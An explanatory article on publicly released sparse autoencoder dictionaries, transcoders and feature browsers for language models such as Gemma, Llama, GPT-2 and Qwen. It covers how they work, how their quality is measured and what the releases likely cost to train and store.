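# Open sparse autoencoder releases and feature browsers: what they cost, who used them and what they returned

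## What are released dictionaries, feature browsers and circuit tracers?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, by combining a few directions from a long learned list. Each direction is called a latent, and the full list is called a dictionary. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by breaking its computation into parts. Researchers in this field train dictionaries hoping that many latents will match concepts a person can recognise, such as Polish surnames or legal wording.

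Few groups outside industry can afford to train dictionaries for every layer of a modern model. Since 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai and others have published theirs, and people have built tools around them. A released dictionary is a set of weights that anyone can download, and a suite is a release of many dictionaries covering many places in one model or model family. A feature browser is a website where people look up a latent and see which texts activate it. One such browser, Neuronpedia, hosts dictionaries from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Fudan team. A circuit tracer is software that works out which latents influenced which others while a model produced a particular token. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for doing this.

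### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token, at every place in the network, it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector without looking at the others. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

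x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector is a running total of the earlier sublayers' outputs. Researchers call this total the residual stream. A dictionary can take its activations from the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output, and the large suites cover all three.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

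Most neurons, the individual entries of the vector inside an MLP, are poor units to inspect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and its firing has several unrelated possible explanations.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks trained on synthetic data. One network had five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them. When every feature was always present, the network represented the two most important at right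 angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

This arrangement is much more useful in larger spaces. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference. When a feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with its own also appears faintly present. Sparsity limits this interference because rare features are seldom present at the same time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features. Rare features are therefore well suited to superposition, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence*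 (2026) suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less overlap.

It is less clear how far this carries over to real language models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Bricken and colleagues later found that superposition cannot be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, because they appear even in networks built to exclude it. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training to predict text favours a neuron that responds to both. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, also acknowledge published counterexamples to the hypothesis that every concept is a single straight direction, but keep it as a useful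 framework. SAEs rely on these assumptions, so where a model represents something in another way, the dictionary will miss it or break it into pieces.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list of latent strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

If x has n entries and the dictionary has M latents, M is much larger than n. This M is the width of the dictionary. Each row of W_enc measures how strongly x points towards one latent, each column of W_dec is the direction which that latent adds back, and the b terms are constant offsets. The function σ sets most strengths to zero. Training adjusts the weights over billions of tokens to minimise

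loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Nobody supplies labels or a list of concepts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, use the word "latent" for the learned directions so as to keep them apart from the "features" that the model is supposed to contain, since whether the two coincide is an open empirical matter.

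A numerical example illustrates the choice of σ. Suppose an activation has two entries and a dictionary has five latents, whose directions point to the corners of a pentagon in this order: French, legal wording, computer code, sport and cooking. Suppose also that each encoder row equals the matching decoder column and all offsets are zero. A token of French text has the activation (2, 0), which is the French direction at strength 2. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so the encoder's raw scores are 2 for French, 0.62 for both legal wording and cooking, and negative for the other two.

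| Activation function | Strengths (French, legal, code, sport, cooking) | Latents active | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2, 0.62, 0, 0, 0.62 | 3 | (2.38, 0) | 0.15 |
| ReLU with an offset of −0.62 | 1.38, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | (1.38, 0) | 0.38 |
| TopK with K = 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | (2, 0) | 0 |

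ReLU, the function in the earliest SAEs, only replaces negative scores with zero, so interference gets through and two latents fire when they should not. Lowering every score with an offset stops those two from firing but also makes the French latent too weak. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify this trade-off as the basic defect of ReLU dictionaries. These dictionaries normally train with an L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths, which makes the problem worse because it reduces the strength of a correct latent along with the number of active ones.

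TopK keeps only the K highest scores, so the developer can set the number of active latents directly and drop the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used it for OpenAI's dictionaries in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). JumpReLU, which Google DeepMind chose, gives each latent its own threshold and passes a score through unchanged only if it exceeds that threshold. The penalty is then the number of active latents. Because this number changes in jumps, ordinary training has no slope to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope from scores within a narrow window around the threshold.

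A second token, from a French contract, shows how TopK and JumpReLU differ. It has French at strength 2 and legal wording at 1.5, but interference raises the raw scores to 2.46 and 2.12. JumpReLU keeps both latents, while TopK with K = 1 drops the legal latent because the French one scored higher. He et al. avoid this by training with TopK and then switching to a fixed threshold, so that whether a latent is kept depends only on its own score. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens at once, so complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones.

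The differences between training methods are modest for someone who downloads a finished dictionary. On Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK in reconstruction at equal sparsity. Five human raters made 405 judgements without knowing which method had produced each latent, and they found latents from the different methods about equally interpretable.

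### Transcoders, steering and probes

An SAE shows what an activation contains at one place, but not how the next MLP transforms that content. To capture that transformation, a transcoder uses the same encoder-decoder structure but learns to reproduce an MLP sublayer's output from its input. The reconstruction term in the loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖².

The benefit lies in how latents connect. Between two SAEs on either side of an MLP, the influence of one latent on another changes with the input, because it runs through thousands of neurons that switch on and off. Dunefsky and colleagues show that between two transcoders the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one, on the same token, is

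(strength of the earlier latent) × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction)

Only the strength depends on the text. The second factor comes from the weights and is the same for every input. Researchers compared the encoder direction of one latent in GPT-2 small with the model's whole vocabulary, which requires only the weights and no example texts. They found that it favoured fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and concluded that the latent generally fires on Polish surnames.

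Newer releases often include two extensions of the transcoder, the skip transcoder and the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) train skip transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2*. These add a direct linear path from input to output, so the latents need not use capacity on the simple part of the MLP's work. Each latent in a CLT reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. Circuit tracers use either kind to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of which latents led to a given token. Transcoders do not always match SAEs in accuracy. Dunefsky and colleagues found them at least as good on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the set that Lieberum and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did.

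Steering means changing a model's output by intervening on its activations. A researcher can add a direction to the residual stream, such as the difference between the activations for "man" and "woman", or set a latent to a new value. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library in which a user picks a layer, a token position and a latent, sets the strength to, say, 5, and sees how the predictions change. Steering can also test the interpretation of a latent. If turning up a supposed French latent does not push the output towards French, the label is probably wrong or the model does not use the latent in the expected way.

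To train a probe, a researcher starts by choosing a property, then collects activations from texts with and without it and fits a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that separates the two groups. The result is a single direction for that property. Probes can only find properties that somebody thought to label, whereas a dictionary may contain latents that nobody was looking for. Gao and colleagues combined the two methods by assembling 61 labelled datasets on properties such as sentiment and language, and checking whether any single latent could classify the examples in each.

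### Two measures of quality

Developers judge a dictionary mainly by two numbers. The first, L0, is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower L0 means fewer latents for a person to read. The second, often called delta loss, measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token because of what the dictionary left out. Researchers run the model on a large body of text twice, first with the real activation and then with the dictionary's reconstruction passed to the rest of the network in its place. Delta loss is the increase in prediction loss between the two runs.

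A shorter list generally rebuilds the activation less well, so neither measure means much on its own. Comparisons across sites also need care, because Lieberum and colleagues found consistently higher delta loss for residual-stream dictionaries than for MLP or attention ones. They suspect this is because everything later in the network depends on the residual stream, while one sublayer contributes only a small part of it.

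A dictionary can score well even when its reconstruction makes the model much worse. Gao and colleagues replaced an activation in GPT-4 with its reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million latents. The dictionary scored 98.2% on a common older measure, which compares the resulting increase in loss with the increase from erasing the activation entirely. Yet the loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

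A good score also doesn't guarantee that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. Researchers therefore also ask people or language models to explain latents and test the explanations. This approach has weaknesses too. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues had a language model explain the latents of a randomly initialised SAE, the explanations still predicted activations somewhat better than chance, though much worse than explanations of trained SAEs' latents did. McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had no consensus on a reliable metric.

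### Fixed cost and cost per question

The economic case for publishing a suite is that it has a high fixed cost but a low cost for each later question. A probe has almost no fixed cost, but every new question needs its own labelled examples. Lieberum and colleagues likewise describe SAEs as expensive and difficult to train compared with probes and steering vectors, and He and colleagues give avoiding redundant training as a reason for their release.

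The later questions can take very little computing. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces circuits in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with transcoders, and the attribution step for a prompt took seconds on the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two on the 14-billion one. The researcher still has to spend time reading the latents, deciding what they represent and testing the interpretation by steering. If the dictionary has no latent for the property in question, the search finds nothing, and the researcher may need a probe after all. Whether a suite is worth training therefore depends on how many useful answers people get from it before they move on to another model.

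## Who has released what?

Many of the early open dictionaries were for GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI published in 2019 and that interpretability researchers already knew well. Later releases covered larger models that people could still download, and eventually the chat versions of those models. They also covered more layers and sites.

### GPT-2 small and GPT-4

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom published 12 dictionaries, one for the residual stream at each layer of GPT-2 small. The dictionaries have about 25,000 latents each, use the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty, and were trained on 300 million tokens of web text (Bloom, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, 2024). L0 rose from about 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth. Replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss from about 3.3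 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, another project from the same training programme, released dictionaries for the attention output of every layer.

Bloom published the code along with the weights, which helped correct a mistaken claim about the training. Bloom had credited a trick called ghost gradients for the low number of dead latents, which never fire and so take up space in the dictionary without contributing anything. Within a day, a reader found an error in the code for ghost gradients. After further tests, Bloom concluded that the trick had not worked as intended and that making the dictionaries smaller had removed many of the dead latents. The dictionaries were still quite good.

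Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page also lists an OpenAI autoencoder from December 2023 and a much fuller set from June 2024. The June release accompanied work by Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 small and on several models of the GPT-4 family. The largest had 16 million latents and was trained on activations from one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it specialised in predicting the next token.

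Dead latents were a serious obstacle at this scale. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' test runs died. To prevent this, they initialized each latent's encoder row as a copy of its decoder column, so that the latent at first detects the same direction it adds back. They also added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. In ordinary training, dead latents receive no signal. At the end, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead. Gao and colleagues compare this with an Anthropic dictionary of 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

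The public release was more limited. With *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (6 June 2024), OpenAI released the GPT-2 small dictionaries, code for using them, and a web viewer for latents from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* page lists widths of 32K and 128K. The code repository, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders*, has the permissive MIT licence.

OpenAI did not release the weights of the GPT-4 dictionary. They would have been of little use to outsiders, because a dictionary needs activations as input and only somebody with GPT-4's own weights can compute them. A visitor to the viewer can read texts on which a latent fired, such as phrases about people being flawed, but cannot try a new text, turn the latent up or check whether it also fires on something unrelated. These checks matter because OpenAI acknowledged that many latents had no clear pattern and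 that it lacked good ways to validate interpretations. The training method was therefore the more useful product of the GPT-4 work for outside researchers, and the Fudan team, EleutherAI and Alibaba all later used it in some form.

### Gemma Scope and Llama Scope

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, avoided this problem because anyone can download the Gemma 2 models and compute their activations. It was also much more comprehensive. Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of every layer in the 2B and 9B models (the names give the approximate number of parameters in billions). Each site has dictionaries of 16K and 65K latents in the 2B model, and 16K and 131K in the 9B model. With 26 layers in the 2B model and 42 in the 9B model, that comes to 408 dictionaries. They released most of these at several levels of sparsity,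 so users can choose between a shorter list of active latents and a more accurate reconstruction. Including these variants, the release contains over 2,000 dictionaries.

One layer in each of the two models has dictionaries in seven widths, doubling from 16K to about a million, so researchers can study how a broad latent in a narrow dictionary splits into more specific latents in a wider one. The 2B model also has transcoders for all its layers, while the 27B model has residual-stream dictionaries at only three layers.

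Few of the released dictionaries were for chat models, the versions most people use. Developers make a chat model by taking a base model, which is trained to continue text, and training it further on instructions and conversations. Nearly all of Gemma Scope is for base models. The only chat model it covers is the 9B version, with residual-stream dictionaries at three layers.

The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets people reuse and adapt the dictionaries if they give credit. The Gemma 2 models are under Google's own licence, so users have to follow both sets of terms. Google did not publish the training text, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly.

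In October 2024, He and colleagues released Llama Scope, a suite for Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer base model from Meta. At each layer, they trained an SAE on each of the three usual sites and a transcoder for the MLP, all in two widths, 32K and 128K. The suite therefore has 4 × 32 × 2 = 256 dictionaries, a quarter of which are transcoders. Their training text, SlimPajama, is public, and they released their software for training, interpreting and visualising dictionaries, so a group with enough computing power could repeat or extend the work. However, their model card has no licence tag, which leaves the terms of reuse less clear than Google's.

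Llama Scope also made three changes to TopK. One was the switch to a fixed threshold after training, and another was a new way of choosing the K latents. Ordinary TopK ranks latents by strength, but a latent's contribution to the reconstruction is its strength multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. For example, a latent with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 contributes 2, while one with strength 1.5 and a direction of length 2 contributes 3, yet TopK with K = 1 would drop the second. Earlier developers prevented this by rescaling every direction to length 1 after each training step. He and colleagues instead rank latents by the product and rescale only once, after training. They suspect that repeated rescaling adds noise to training.

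Their other change was to start training with a limit of 4,096 active latents per token, equal to the number of entries in the activation, and lower it to K over the first tenth of training. When they kept K fixed, some latents did not fire until about halfway through training. In their comparison with the older ReLU design, TopK reduced L0 from about 150 to 50 while reconstructing activations at least as well.

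The Fudan team later extended the suite to a reasoning model with Llama Scope R1, released in February 2025 according to Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made the model by training Llama-3.1-8B on text from its much larger reasoning model, R1. The new dictionaries have 32K latents each and cover the residual stream. According to Neuronpedia, one version was trained on 400 million tokens of SlimPajama and 400 million of worked mathematics, so half of its training data resembles the long reasoning that the model produces.

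Two other organisations released a few dictionaries for Llama models rather than full suites. In January 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* from Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered one dictionary for each model, at layers 50 and 19 respectively. Goodfire trained them on real chatbot conversations and used them in its commercial product. The 70B dictionary, Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, is for the chat version and has Meta's Llama 3.3 licence. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, posted residual-stream dictionaries for Llama 3 8B in 2024, but its *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* card describes all but one as early checkpoints from an unfinished run. Its later set for Llama 3.1 8B, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, covers two layers and has an MIT licence. EleutherAI trained these with a variant of TopK from OpenAI that lets users change the number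 of active latents after training.

### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released its second suite on 19 December 2025. McDougall and colleagues called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab that they knew of. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer has 12 SAEs and 8 transcoders. The SAEs cover the same three sites as before, the transcoders come with and without the direct linear path, and both types come in two widths (16K and 262K) and two levels of sparsity. The five sizes have 188 layers in total, so the base and chat versions together have about 7,500 of these dictionaries. Four layers of each model also have further variants, including residual-stream dictionaries with about a million latents.

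The chat coverage is the clearest improvement for anyone studying refusals or jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. McDougall and colleagues made the chat dictionaries by further training the base versions on chat data, using prompts from public collections and responses from the Gemma chat models. This was faster than training from scratch, and a latent in the chat dictionary usually has a counterpart in the base one, so researchers can compare the two directly.

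The suite also includes dictionaries that span several layers. A concept that persists through the network normally gets a separate latent in each layer's SAE, but a crosscoder can represent it with a single latent because it learns to reconstruct the activations of several layers together. Each Gemma Scope 2 crosscoder covers four layers, and each latent reads from one of them and writes to that layer and the later ones, as in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The suite's CLTs span the whole model but exist only for the 270M and 1B sizes, probably because the number of connections between layers grows quadratically with depth. A CLT needs decoder weights for 171 pairs of reading and writing layers in the smallest model, which has 18 layers, and would need them for 1,953 pairs in the largest, which has 62.

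McDougall and colleagues also changed the training to address problems with the first suite, including feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for French cities and another for Paris. Because the penalty favours using few latents at once, the Paris latent may learn to add back the French-city direction too, and the French-city latent then stops firing on Paris. A researcher using it to find mentions of French cities would miss Paris. Matryoshka training reduces this problem by also requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the later latents. If that part contains the French-city latent but not the Paris one, the French-city latent still has to fire on Paris.

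They also wanted to choose L0 in advance, as TopK users can, while keeping JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent. The new loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (2/L*) · (L0 − L*)²

where L* is the number of active latents the developer wants. The penalty is zero at that number and grows in both directions, whereas the original Gemma Scope penalty always pushed towards fewer latents. Another penalty discourages latents that fire very often, which their automated tests found slightly harder to interpret. In its aggressive form it removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

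The licence is again CC-BY-4.0. The suite is much larger than the older one, but its dictionaries are for Gemma 3, so the older suite is still useful for experiments that depend on Gemma 2.

### Qwen-Scope and the volunteers

Alibaba's Qwen team released its SAE suite on 30 April 2026, according to the news site gmt8press (2026). *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Each group has one residual-stream dictionary per model layer, which adds up to 544 dictionaries. Widths run from 32K to 128K, and TopK keeps 50 or 100 latents. The paper also demonstrates uses in steering, evaluation, data preparation and training.

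Qwen-Scope added coverage of mixture-of-experts models, which the earlier suites lacked. In these models, each MLP consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses roughly 3 billion for any one token. The team also gave both of its mixture-of-experts models a wider set of dictionaries to capture finer detail. The wider dictionaries all keep 100 latents active and the narrower ones all keep 50, so users cannot tell whether a difference between them comes from width or sparsity.

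In other respects the suite is narrower than Google's. It has no transcoders and no dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs. Six of the seven models are base versions, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is a chat version. The training text is Alibaba's own and not public. The weights are under a Qwen-specific licence, and Qwen forbids some uses of the tools in a model card.

Volunteers and small research teams have covered some of the models that the large suites leave out. Neuronpedia lists SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the 7B version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It also lists one by Bartosz Cywinski for the 32B version of Olmo 3. Andy Arditi trained SAEs for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Other suites were made for a particular project, such as *REINS-SAE*, which covers every layer of two small Qwen3.5 models and was made for a 2026 paper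 on steering models towards refusal.

The smaller projects usually train on much less text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has a dictionary for each of the model's 64 layers, but each was trained on only 110 million tokens, almost all about programming. Lieberum and colleagues used between 4 and 16 billion tokens per dictionary. A suite like this may work well for programming, as intended, but there is little reason to expect it to have good latents for law or medicine.

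### The suites compared

| Suite | Models | Sites | Widths | Dictionaries | Licence | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-2 small | Include residual stream and attention output | 32K, 128K | Several per layer | MIT | No |
| Gemma Scope, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP; transcoders for 2B | 16K to 1M | Over 400, or over 2,000 with sparsity variants | CC-BY-4.0 | 9B only, at three layers |
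| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | 32K, 128K | 256 | No licence tag | No |
| Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders, crosscoders; CLTs for 270M and 1B | 16K to 1M | About 7,500, plus variants at four layers and multi-layer dictionaries | CC-BY-4.0 | All sizes |
| Qwen-Scope, April 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | 544 | Qwen's own | Qwen3.5-27B only |

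The totals are not directly comparable. Google's totals include the same site at several levels of sparsity, and a dictionary with 16K latents counts as much as one with a million. There are also far fewer distinct concepts than latents. Lieberum and colleagues expected many of Gemma Scope's more than 30 million latents to overlap. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, they found that latents from different layers often represented roughly the same concept, and they had to filter out the repeats.

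### When coverage of every layer matters

For many questions a few layers are enough. Because the residual stream accumulates the output of each layer, a dictionary halfway through the network can already show much of what the model has computed about a text. Finding a latent for fraudulent emails, or making a model talk like a pirate, requires only one layer where the model represents that concept clearly. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the four-layer subset for this kind of work, with a width of 262K and a medium L0 of 30 to 60. The model card for one of the chat models, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, gives similar advice for everything except full circuit analysis.

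A release that covers only one layer may cover the wrong one for a given question. Goodfire's users have a dictionary only for layer 50 of the 70B model, so they have none for layer 30 even if the model represents a property more clearly there. A suite that covers the residual stream at every layer lets researchers compare layers and see roughly where a concept first appears.

Explaining how a model reached an answer requires dictionaries at more layers. Suppose increasing a latent's activation at layer 10 makes another latent fire at layer 20. With dictionaries at only those two layers, a researcher can establish that the first latent influences the second, but not what happened in between. The model might have used several intermediate concepts or copied the information forward. Lieberum and colleagues considered a comprehensive suite of dictionaries essential for this analysis, and OpenAI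 listed its GPT-4 dictionary's coverage of only one layer as a limitation for the same reason.

With residual-stream dictionaries at every layer, as in Qwen-Scope, a researcher can see that a concept appeared between layers 14 and 15 but not directly whether attention or the MLP put it there. Transcoders at every layer make the MLP's part much easier to follow, so Google DeepMind recommends them for attribution graphs. For larger models it suggests the 16K versions, because wider dictionaries give a more detailed graph but can require a very large amount of computation when every layer has hundreds of thousands of latents.

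## What did the releases cost to make?

None of the large releases came with a price in dollars, and only Google DeepMind has published figures for a whole suite. Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 needed about 3.2 × 10^23 operations and Gemma Scope needed over a fifth of that, or more than about 6 × 10^22. Lieberum and colleagues also saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22,500 terabytes) of activations to disk.

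For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues report about 110 petabytes of stored data, five times as much as for Gemma Scope, and over a trillion trained parameters, but they give no figure for compute. The parameter figure is a loose lower limit, because the dictionaries with 262K latents for the 27B model alone have more than 3 trillion parameters. Each of the model's 62 layers has ten of these dictionaries for the base version and ten for the chat version, and most have about 2.8 billion parameters each. If the base-version dictionaries were each trained on 8 billion tokens, as most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries were, training them would have taken about 8 × 10^22 operations, more than training all of Gemma Scope.

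The other developers disclose much less. *Llama Scope* describes the hardware setup but gives no total for compute or GPU time. For the GPT-4 dictionary, Gao and colleagues report 40 billion training tokens and weights split 512 ways across processors, but GPT-4's activation size is secret, so outsiders cannot work out the rest. *Qwen-Scope* lists widths and layers but no token count, hardware or compute. The estimates for Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope in this table assume 8 billion tokens per dictionary, and the true numbers could be several times lower or higher.

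| Release | Published figures | Training compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Over 20% of GPT-3's compute; about 20 PiB stored; 4 to 16 billion tokens per dictionary | About 6 × 10^22 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | About 110 petabytes stored; over 1 trillion parameters | Not disclosed; probably above 8 × 10^22 |
| Llama Scope | Hardware setup, but no totals | Not disclosed; about 8 × 10^21 at 8 billion tokens |
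| OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary | 40 billion tokens; weights split 512 ways | Not disclosed |
| Qwen-Scope | Widths and layers only | Not disclosed; about 1.2 × 10^22 at 8 billion tokens |

### The cost of one dictionary

The rule of six operations per parameter per token also works for a dictionary:

compute = 6 × (2 × activation size × width) × tokens

A sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pairing of an activation entry with a latent, so the number of parameters is about twice the activation size times the number of latents. Gemma 2 9B has an activation size of 3,584, so a dictionary with 131K latents for this model has about 0.94 billion parameters. Training it on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^19 operations.

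Google's own timing provides a check on this. Lieberum and colleagues processed one batch of 4,096 tokens for such a dictionary in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. At that rate, eight billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, take about 24 hours, or 195 chip-hours. Each chip would then perform 64 trillion operations a second, about half of its maximum, which is close to the 50.8% the paper reports.

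Storing 8 billion activations from a single site in a single layer takes 115 terabytes, or a little over 100 tebibytes (TiB), because each activation has 3,584 entries and each entry takes 4 bytes at the 32-bit precision that Google used. According to He et al., the text itself takes only 2 bytes per token, while an activation of Llama-3.1-8B takes 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision.

The dollar estimates here assume that an hour on one TPUv3 chip costs $1 to $2 and that storing a terabyte on disk for a month costs $10 to $20. These are round numbers, not quotes, and the estimates change in proportion to them. Training the dictionary would cost about $200 to $400. Producing the activations also means running Gemma on the 8 billion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token. For a layer halfway through the network, only half of the model has to run, so this takes about 7 × 10^19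 operations, or $300 to $600 at the same efficiency. The total is about $500 to $1,000. Storing the activations for a month would add $1,150 to $2,300, but a researcher who needs only one dictionary can train it while the model runs and store almost nothing.

A small research grant could therefore pay for one dictionary or several. Many volunteers spend even less because they use fewer tokens. The model card *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50* describes a dictionary with 65K latents for one layer of Qwen3-8B, trained in July 2026 on about 100 million tokens. By the same formula and prices, it cost less than $20, including running the model. Its reconstruction captures about 77% of the variance in the activations. The 64 dictionaries of *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, each trained on 110 million tokens, together took about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, less than half of what Google used for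 one wide dictionary.

### From one dictionary to a suite

The number of dictionaries is large because the releases cover every site at several widths and levels of sparsity. For Gemma 2 9B, one dictionary per site makes 126. Gemma Scope has two widths at each site, and its total of over 2,000 dictionaries suggests about five levels of sparsity for each width. That makes about 1,260 dictionaries for the 9B model alone.

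The formula accounts for nearly all of the compute that Google reported. Training Gemma Scope with one level of sparsity for each combination of site and width would have taken about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. Offering users five levels brings the total to about 5.9 × 10^22, or 19% of GPT-3's compute. A group that chose one sparsity in advance could therefore have covered the same layers and sites with about a fifth of the compute.

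Width affects the cost of a single dictionary even more. A dictionary with a million latents has eight times as many parameters as one with 131K, and Google also trained these larger dictionaries on twice as many tokens, so each needed 16 times the compute. At the assumed prices, training one for the 9B model would cost $3,000 to $6,000. Gemma Scope includes million-latent dictionaries at only three layers of the 2B model and three of the 9B model, but these six sites account for about 30% of the suite's training compute, assuming that each has dictionaries at as many sparsity levels as the other sites.

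Wider dictionaries need more training tokens because each latent fires less often and so has fewer examples to learn from. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to level off grew with width to the power 0.65. Doubling the width therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and twice the compute per token, which roughly triples the total compute. They did not have enough compute to train their dictionary of 16 million latents to that point. If GPT-4's activations had 10,000 entries, a guess made only for illustration, the formula would give about 7.7 × 10^22 operations for this one dictionary, more than for all of Gemma Scope. More efficient code would lower that figure considerably, but training a single dictionary takes little compute only at moderate widths.

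At 64 trillion operations per chip per second, Gemma Scope's 6 × 10^22 operations take about 270,000 chip-hours, which would cost $270,000 to $550,000. Storing its 20 PiB of activations would cost $225,000 to $450,000 a month. Lieberum and colleagues discuss storage periods of 10 to 100 days. Compute and storage together would cost from about $350,000, with low prices and 10 days of storage, to about $2 million, with high prices and everything kept for 100 days. Google owns its chips and disks, so its real cost may have been below this range. For Gemma Scope 2, storage alone would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million a month.

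### Why Google stored the activations

Storing 20 PiB of activations saved Google a large amount of computation, even though anyone with the model can compute them again. Processing 8 billion tokens with the full 9B model takes about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, three times as many as training one 131K dictionary. If Google had run the model again for each of the roughly 1,260 dictionaries, stopping halfway through the network on average, it would have used about 9 × 10^22 operations just to produce activations, which is more than it took to train the whole suite.

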